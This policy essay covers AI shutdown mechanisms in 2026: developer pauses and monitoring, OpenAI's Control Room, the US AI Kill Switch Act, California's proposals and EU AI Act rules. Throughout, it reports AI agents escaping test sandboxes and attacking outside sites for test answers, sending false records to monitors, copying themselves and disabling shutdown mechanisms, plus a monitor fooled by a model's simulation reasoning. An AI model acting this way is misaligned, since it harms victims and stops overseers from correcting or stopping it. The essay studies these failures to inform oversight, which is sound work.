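OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any advanced training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards through trial and error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company now also reviews a model before its staff may use it and again before release.

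A government could likewise require a permit for dangerous tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes precautions that could serve as conditions. Anthropic has asked outside testers to confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close human supervision. They should also check that the task is possible. This last condition matters because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July came from that group. An inspector could verify such precautions much more easily than a model's general safety.

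A permit would not have been enough by itself, because checks made before a test can miss problems. Somebody also has to watch the test while it runs and be able to stop it. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave so recklessly. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did this only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how they would act on the real internet.

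### From two and a half hours to 35 seconds

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also introduced a rule for the most serious alerts, which requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule makes stopping the default, as did the procedure that Salem adopted after its breakers stuck.

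On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. If this alert was one of the most serious kind, staff missed the 30-minute deadline, which OpenAI had announced a month earlier, by two hours. Stan (2026) connects the delay with American lawmakers' push for AI kill switches in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

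Within a week of that incident, OpenAI announced a pause in training and testing its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. Both pauses were shutdown orders. They gave OpenAI time to repair its systems, but a company can't rely on such an order to catch an agent already on the internet.

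In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster way to stop individual jobs. A central system tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) that the monitoring software sends Control Room the number of the job that has to stop. The next time that job asks a model for output, the computers running the model check its permission and refuse. The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI wants to eliminate, comes from a temporary store of permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the models refuse every request until it is working again. This protects against a failure like the one in September, but it also halts jobs unnecessarily whenever Control Room itself has a fault.

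The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the response, which is stopping the run. On 20 September, OpenAI took up to 18 minutes to notice and acknowledge the problem and 150 minutes to stop the run. With a 35-second stop, the total would have fallen from 168 minutes to less than 19. In July the same device would have saved almost no time, because OpenAI did not know for ten days that it needed to stop anything. Even 35 seconds is too slow for some attacks, such as CrowdStrike's example of an intruder who moved between computers in 27 seconds. Cutting off a model also does not remove programs that it has already left on other people's machines.

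The halts differ in how much they leave to people:

| Situation | What happens automatically | What waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI training job reaches the internet | Monitoring stops the job | Approval to restart |
| OpenAI's monitoring finds other dangerous behaviour | An alert or a pause, depending on the risk | After an alert, the order to stop, with a 30-minute limit for the most serious |
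| OpenAI's Control Room fails | Models refuse all requests from the jobs it covers | Repairing it |
| An Anthropic model tries to escape a test, or unexpectedly gets online | A filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts staff | Deciding what to do next |
| A developer considers pausing its training | Nothing | The whole decision |

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports the first of these halts in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In August, OpenAI still described fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as a goal, which it now seems to have partly reached. Its protection for business customers is less complete. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system can block some conversations automatically but can only send alerts about others, and it doesn't cover one of the main ways customers' software connects to the models.

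An automatic halt works only if the monitoring that triggers it detects the failure. Anthropic tested its new monitors on its past incidents. Those designed to block actions immediately caught the behaviour reliably, but another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor came to the same conclusion from reading that reasoning, so both would have failed for the same reason, as the two breakers at Salem did.

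Anthropic found that its human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. This is a good reason to let the automatic system stop a job first and have people decide afterwards whether to restart it, at least in testing, where a false halt does little more than waste time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Both developers have also begun to let outsiders monitor them from inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. It compared the six to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

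A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An investigation's agreed scope can matter more than the investigators' right to publish. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. They received about 1,300 records of agents at work and learned a great deal about why the agents attacked. Those dates excluded the warnings of May and June and the six days between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery of it. The public therefore has mainly OpenAI's own account of why its response took so long. METR's later agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents was broader.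 It covered records from outside the period of the incidents, allowed employees to share confidential information, and ran for eight weeks with the option of an extension.

Embedded evaluators are best suited to problems that develop over weeks, such as the messages that OpenAI's agents began leaving in May. An evaluator who saw and understood those messages could have raised the alarm long before July. But evaluators may fail to recognise an important warning sign, as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse did, and they are unlikely to help with an attack that lasts an hour.

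### Can the public rely on voluntary measures?

The best argument for leaving these measures to the developers is speed. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and published its findings a week later. In that time, a legislature could have done little more than schedule a hearing. Developers also know their own systems best, which is one of Shavell's reasons for preferring liability to detailed rules. A law written in 2025 would probably not have specified a monitor that reads a model's reasoning or a check that a hacking puzzle has a solution.

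The developers have also made sacrifices to detect and disclose failures. OpenAI expects its monitoring to use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Anthropic disclosed intrusions that it could probably have kept secret for some time, because the victims it reached had not noticed them.

But disclosure also depends heavily on a company's willingness to speak. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A day after their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, and it promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed employees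 told Reuters they had known about the episode for weeks.

When a company doesn't disclose a failure, other companies can also take longer to discover their own. Anthropic found its first three incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had understood what its team saw in late May and published it then, Anthropic might have searched its own records two months sooner.

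Voluntary measures also vary from one company to another. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary. Anthropic did, however, suspend some higher-risk training for several weeks. Each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume. A company that pauses less gains time on its rivals, and customers can't easily tell which company's monitoring works.

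The developers should probably keep designing the halts, because they can improve them faster than a regulator could write rules for them. There is a much stronger case for requiring developers to tell victims promptly and to prove to an outsider that a halt works. Like Knight Capital, which judged its own controls, OpenAI didn't learn that its automatic shutdown didn't work until it needed it. Both AI developers accept the need for some outside constraints. Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable way of slowing AI development, and OpenAI wants Congress to make national safety requirements mandatory.

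## Government shutdown powers: a federal bill and California's plan

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and resume their work. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model. California's governor has proposed a similar power for the state, along with standards and testing that would apply before anything went wrong. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

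The federal bill would create a shutdown order, which would come too late for an abrupt failure. The order could limit a failure that lasts for days, but only if the government finds out about it and the company that receives the order still controls the model.

### Whom the federal bill covers

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It covers models whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. A company would have to comply if it runs such a model, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would update these definitions every year.

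The revenue test would exempt a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing on sale, however dangerous its model. A company whose sales rose sharply in 2027 would not have to comply until 2028.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down completely. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures based on how serious and immediate the danger is. A company might slow the model, reduce its computing power, disable one of its abilities, or move its users to an earlier version. OpenAI moved users to an earlier version in April 2025 to replace the flattering update to GPT-4o.

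The bill sets no limit on how long a shutdown may take, and it doesn't require anyone to test the switch beforehand. The government would publish voluntary standards for shutting models down. It would check a company's shutdown only after the company confirmed that it had carried out the order.

The bill also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This could excuse a failure like the one on 20 September, when OpenAI's automatic shutdown didn't work. A company that never tested its switch might not discover a defect until an emergency, and the 30 days would start only then.

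The government could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The larger fine would be crushing for a company that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in over $20 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. Such a company would probably worry more about the Attorney General asking a court to enforce the order.

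### Four kinds of incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, or interference with one.
- Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- A model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
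- Loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions about critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own weights.

Only one trigger requires a minimum amount of harm (10 deaths or $100 million), so the Secretary would not always have to wait for a disaster before acting. A model hiding its actions from a monitor would be enough.

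The definition of loss of control may be too broad. The flattering version of GPT-4o might meet it, since the model arguably pursued its users' approval, a goal OpenAI had not intended. An order must be proportionate to the incident, which offers some protection against overreaction, but a Secretary looking for a reason to intervene could probably find one.

Slow harms could qualify too, because the bill sets no time limit for the 10 deaths. A chatbot that contributed to 10 suicides over several years might meet the threshold. The Secretary would then have to determine that the chatbot had caused those deaths, a question the families suing OpenAI are still asking a court to decide.

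### Would the bill have covered the July attack?

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to the government's action against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither event clearly fits the bill's definitions.

A covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its flaws. Semafor reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills, so OpenAI could argue that the whole attack took place during structured testing. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured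 testing", so such testing may not have to take place in a controlled environment.

OpenAI could also argue that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype. The bill covers companies that make "such technology" available to others, and a court might decide that this wording excludes a model nobody outside the company can use.

The published text of the bill is dated 13 July, six days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, so the drafters could not have had the attack in mind when they exempted testing. They presumably wanted companies to be free to provoke dangerous behaviour in a laboratory without having to report it each time they succeeded. That aim is sensible, and Congress could preserve it by ending the exemption as soon as a model affects a system outside the test.

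The action against Anthropic's models began on 12 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The sponsors say the Department of Commerce stopped the two models because they were so good at hacking, and complain that it had to use an export law awkwardly to do so. Under the bill, though, a dangerous ability counts as a covered incident only if the model conceals it. Otherwise, the Secretary would have to wait until somebody used the ability to do serious damage or the model itself misbehaved.

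Some of the bill's supporters describe a stronger power than the one it contains. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), praised it for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". A credible risk would be enough for the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare, but not for a government order.

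### How long an order would take

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither has to approve it, but even a short consultation takes time, and it can't begin until somebody tells the government about the incident. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and the bill sets no shorter deadline for emergencies.

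Even if the company reported at once, the Secretary established the facts in an hour, the consultation took another hour, and the company stopped the model in 35 seconds, all of which would be unusually fast, the response would take just over two hours. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A loss that started at $1,000 and doubled every five minutes would reach almost $17 billion in two hours, provided that much money was exposed.

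The thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million measure harm already done, and crossing them does not automatically stop anything, as tripping a circuit breaker would.

Two hours would be soon enough for many other failures. OpenAI's agents spent six days breaking into its internal network before the company noticed. If a model harmed one customer on Monday and would harm others later in the week, an order on Tuesday would protect most of them. The shutdown power would be most valuable when a company knows about a problem and refuses to stop, perhaps because it doubts the danger or fears losing business to a rival.

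For abrupt failures, the switch the bill requires is more useful than the Secretary's power to order its use. A company could connect the switch to an automatic monitor, as OpenAI has done with some of its training jobs, and stop a model without waiting for a government order. The Secretary could perhaps require this in the rules on graduated measures, although the bill doesn't mention automatic halts.

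A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so a mistaken halt could last a week before the company knew the result. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it. Stopping first and arguing later makes sense in an emergency, and Salem's operators adopted the same principle. The weakness is that the same official would issue the order and reconsider it.

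The bill would exempt incident reports from public-records laws. Companies may report more candidly if they don't expect publicity, but other developers might not learn from the reports. Anthropic began looking for its own incidents because OpenAI had announced the attack on Hugging Face. A confidential report would not have prompted that search unless officials had passed on a warning, and the bill doesn't require them to do so.

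### Matching the stop to the incident

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology point out that different incidents need to be stopped in different ways. If a criminal is using a commercial model, its developer can restrict that person's access. If an agent has escaped without its developer's knowledge, people at several companies may have to act together, and the measures will probably be broader. A data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building, and a network operator can block one address or thousands. Broader measures are more likely to stop the agent but do more damage to everyone else.

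The company that controls the right switch may not be the developer. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), describes a ladder of increasingly drastic responses and who would have to carry them out. The Secretary's orders would reach only some of those people:

| Response | Who would carry it out | Could the Secretary order it under the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke logins or disconnect the agent from the network | Developer or cloud provider | Yes for a covered developer; for a cloud provider only if it is covered too |
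| Shut down the model | Developer | Yes, but only for copies it controls |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | Only if the operator is a covered company |
| Cut the data centre's internet connections | Network companies | Generally no |
| Cut its electricity | Utility or grid operator | No |

Colgan and colleagues give an example in which a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for hacking and runs it on rented computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates new logins for itself. It also sends the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

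This failure is slow enough for a shutdown order, but the bill would not let the Secretary send one to anyone able to carry it out. The firm probably earns much less than $500 million from the model, and the original developer has no control over the adapted copy. A court could order the data centre to act, but that would take time.

Cutting the electricity would not be a reliable alternative. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally do it quickly. In two recent events, backup power also kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. An agent that can copy itself to other computers might do so before the power went off.

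Models that anyone can download are even harder to stop. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a reproduced report on a television interview, Lieu says the bill as written would not affect them. Once a developer has released such a model, people can change it however they like, which Lieu calls "a difficult problem". Lieu might later include these models in an alert system, but an alert cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

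### Rival bills in Congress

The Kill Switch Act competes with several broader proposals. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would also override state laws, make AI companies owe the public a duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

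A coalition of campaign groups then asked Senate leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. The coalition argued that the summer's incidents had shown the limits of voluntary transparency.

The latest bills come much closer to these demands. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals on 4 December, not including the Kill Switch Act. All three would create a Department of Commerce regulator to evaluate advanced models and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

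The SAFE AI Act comes from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a draft followed within about two weeks. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a guide for companies' risk managers, the outline would let the government stop a model that poses a "serious and immediate danger". Officials could then act before an incident, which the Kill Switch Act doesn't allow.

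Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The Act would require approval only at release, so it would not have covered the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The Bureau of AI reports that it would introduce civil penalties for near misses and give independent verifiers access inside AI companies. The penalties resemble Weil's proposal to charge companies for disasters they narrowly avoid, except that a regulator would collect the money. It wouldn't need to wait for a victim to sue, so it could penalise near misses that hurt nobody.

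In August, Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the end of the year. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

### California's route to a shutdown power

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to be able to shut down their models completely, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it was not based on enough evidence about what AI systems could do. He then convened a group of experts, whose 2025 report did not mention a kill switch.

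SB 53, which Newsom signed later that year, took what a California State Assembly analysis calls a "light-touch approach". The law relies mostly on disclosure. Developers of the most advanced models choose their own safety practices and publish them. According to a later analysis (California State Assembly, 2025), they must report a serious incident to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

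SB 53's 24-hour reporting deadline is the most useful provision for a fast failure, although it would still be much too slow for an abrupt one. The law gives California early warning but no power to shut a model down. The Kill Switch Act would give the federal government that power, but a company could wait 15 days before reporting the emergency. A law that combined the 24-hour deadline with the shutdown power would improve on both.

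*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to learn before regulating more heavily. Regulating too soon may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Disclosure gives the government evidence in the meantime. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Learning first is a reasonable strategy as long as smaller incidents give warning before a disaster. The incidents of 2026 were such warnings, and California responded within months.

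In 2026, Newsom signed two laws on verifying companies' disclosures. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In an executive order on 18 September, Newsom told state agencies to implement both laws faster and asked a new group of experts to study how the state and companies could shut down dangerous models.

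California published its recommendations on 18 November in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents and prepare verified plans for shutting their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

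California's plan would do more than the Kill Switch Act to prevent abrupt failures. Testing would take place during development, when most of the known intrusions of 2026 happened. An independent check of the shutdown plans could also have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before the company needed to use it. The plan's value depends on how thorough the checks are, because a verifier that reads a company's description of its shutdown switch will learn much less than one that watches the switch stop a running model.

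A cap on self-improvement is a fixed limit, which Weitzman's analysis favours when damage may jump at a threshold. If AI systems could suddenly start improving themselves much faster than people can check them, a government that waited for evidence might lose its chance to act. But to enforce a cap, regulators need something to measure. Models already help with AI research, and a company could say that its system does not improve itself "without human input" because an employee approves each design. Regulators would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

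The recommendations need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start work on it after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Objections to shutdown powers

Critics doubt that officials would know when to use these powers. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. The Bureau of AI similarly notes that an "emergency" and a "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement that nobody can measure.

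The objection is sound, but precise triggers have drawbacks too. The Kill Switch Act's $100 million trigger is clear, yet officials may not be able to add up the damage until long after the failure. A vague trigger lets them respond to something lawmakers did not foresee. A law could combine the two by listing events that always justify at least a temporary stop, such as a model leaving its test environment, and letting officials judge other cases.

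A government might also use the power for political or commercial ends. Other countries already worry about this because many of the models they rely on are American. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" after the White House abruptly restricted new models.

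Lieu answers that the government needs "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The export law episode supports this argument, since officials stopped two models without any legislation written for the purpose. The bill would at least require a listed incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and would let a court review the order. But it would leave the government's other powers in place, so an administration that found these conditions inconvenient could still use export law.

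Others think a kill switch wouldn't work. In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen trace the idea to science fiction scenarios, such as an AI that disables air traffic control and changes its servers' passwords to lock people out. In *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way*, Wintermeier objects that the switch metaphor hides how models work and how they get out of control.

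AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the mechanism that would switch them off, according to Semafor. This behavior makes a way to stop them more important, but also less reliable. A switch should therefore not depend on the model's cooperation or on any password it could change. OpenAI's Control Room partly follows this principle, because the computers running a model refuse its requests if the system that grants permission breaks down.

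Even a switch that works can hurt people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses, and a hospital or an electricity company could have more at stake. The danger is greatest when many organizations use the same model, because one order would affect them all. Stock exchanges can limit the harm from a false halt by reopening after 15 minutes, but the Kill Switch Act sets no expiry time for an order.

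The bill addresses some of the problem. Companies would have to warn users affected by an order, as far as practicable. When writing the rules on shutdown abilities, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that controls would help companies sell AI for more demanding uses, because "brakes are the reason cars go fast". A hospital might be more willing to buy a model that its developer can stop safely, but it would want to know how a shutdown would affect its patients.

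Lieu compares the bill to crash testing and says it would not slow companies' model development. But carmakers crash-test a car before they sell it, and the bill never requires a test of the switch. The Bureau of AI advises companies to run drills that record who can disable a system, how long it takes and what else stops working. A law could require such drills every year, with the officials who would issue the shutdown order taking part. The officials would then know their response time before an emergency, and hospitals and other users could find out whether their backups work.

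## The European Union: checks before sale, reporting deadlines and liability

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains much of what American lawmakers are still debating. Companies must check high-risk systems before selling them, monitor them afterwards and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require a company to withdraw a model, and a separate law makes developers liable for some kinds of harm. Of the four tools, only the circuit breaker is largely absent. The Act requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system, with a stop button or something similar, and leave it in a safe state, but it has no general requirement that systems halt automatically.

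### Checks before sale

Some high-risk systems are safety parts of products such as machinery and medical devices, which other laws already regulate. Others stand alone and help with sensitive decisions in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Before selling either kind, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for data quality, accuracy, security and human oversight.

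For most stand-alone systems, the developer does this check itself, just as Knight Capital assessed its own controls. No official has to approve the result, so the check is closer to pre-deployment testing than to licensing. Outside inspectors mainly check systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, and products that already needed an outside inspection.

A system can also pass the check and become less accurate later, even if nobody changes it. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) points out that data grow stale as society changes. A lending system trained on data from boom years may misjudge applicants in a recession, and a check made before sale would not reveal the problem.

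These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies. The fault in the invented lender's software cost customers $10,000 a month. If a conformity assessment would have caught it, the 16-month postponement would cost them $160,000.

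The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. The Act places extra duties on the most advanced of them, and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

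The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers severe risks. Before releasing a model, a company must identify the risks, test for them, estimate how likely and how serious they are, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add protections and repeat the process. It must also leave a safety margin, because the tests may have underestimated the model or someone may find a way around the protections. During development, the company must run simpler tests and may continue only while the risks remain acceptable. On paper, then, the Code applies during development, when most of the known intrusions of 2026 happened.

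But each company defines acceptable risk for itself and judges whether its model meets that definition. It must send its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the day of release. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the company sends a shorter one first and the Office believes the company is acting in good faith. Because the company doesn't have to wait for a licence, as a nuclear plant's owner does, the public could be using a model for three weeks before any official has read the full test results.

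### Monitoring and reporting deadlines

The Code requires companies to keep looking for problems after they release a model, for example by collecting complaints, watching public forums or paying outsiders who find flaws. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest protections, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. A company normally can't delay the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. It must generally update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, which is frequent enough for a harm that builds up over years if somebody is measuring it.

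Serious incidents have their own deadlines. Those for high-risk systems are in the European Commission's online edition of *Article 73* of the Act, and those for the most advanced models are in the Code:

| Type of incident | AI Act: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: most advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (roughly, unlawful conduct that harms people in several EU countries) | 2 days | No separate deadline |
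| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |
| What starts the clock | The developer, or in some cases the business using the system, learns of the incident | The developer learns that its model was involved |

These deadlines are outer limits. Under the Act, a developer must normally report as soon as it finds that its system probably caused the incident, and the first report can be incomplete. National authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures. The Act's deadlines will probably have little effect until the other rules for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. For general-purpose models, the Act requires only that companies report "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident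 reporting under the EU AI Act*. The specific deadlines for those models come from the voluntary Code.

The Code's reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers its part in an incident, which favours companies that monitor badly. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on 9 July, but OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July. A report on 25 July would have met the five-day deadline, although the attack had ended 12 days earlier. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident, and its deadline would not have started until then. A stricter rule could count from when a company with reasonable monitoring would have noticed the incident. Courts use a similar test when they decide whether someone sued too late.

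### What the deadlines miss

A report due in two days can't stop a failure that lasts minutes. Even California's 24-hour deadline for imminent threats would be too slow. A report can still help other victims and developers, but only if the officials who receive it warn them.

For slow failures, the main difficulty is deciding when an incident has happened. The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms in the table. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that companies have criticised many of the terms in this definition as vague. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) also identifies applying one threshold consistently as a central problem.

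Suppose a lending system has rejected too many applicants from one ethnic group for ten years. That could count as a breach of fundamental rights law, but each rejection looks ordinary, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares thousands of decisions. The reporting deadline does not start to run until somebody makes that comparison. If the lender operates in several countries, the developer might then have only two days to report a harm that began ten years earlier. A gradual loss of trust in information may never become reportable, because it has no date and perhaps no malfunction.

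A rule for slow harms would need a different trigger. A regulator could require lenders to compare rejection rates every three months and report any gap above a preset size, whether or not anyone had complained. An alarm based on the plant's usual leak rate would have worked similarly at Davis-Besse.

There is disagreement even about when sudden incidents must be reported. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required this report but may not require reports of similar incidents in future. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law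 isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

### Compensation after harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies first put on the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 law. A chatbot released in November 2026 may therefore stay under the old rules for years, although courts may have to decide when an updated chatbot becomes a new product.

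The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, and its introduction says that an AI developer counts as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance. Victims have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused their injury, but they don't have to show that the developer was careless. If the developer is outside the EU, victims can also claim from its importer or representative inside it. The law doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, so it may leave out some of the downloadable models that are hardest to shut down.

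Proving a defect in an AI system can be very hard, so the directive helps victims in several ways:

- Once a victim has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
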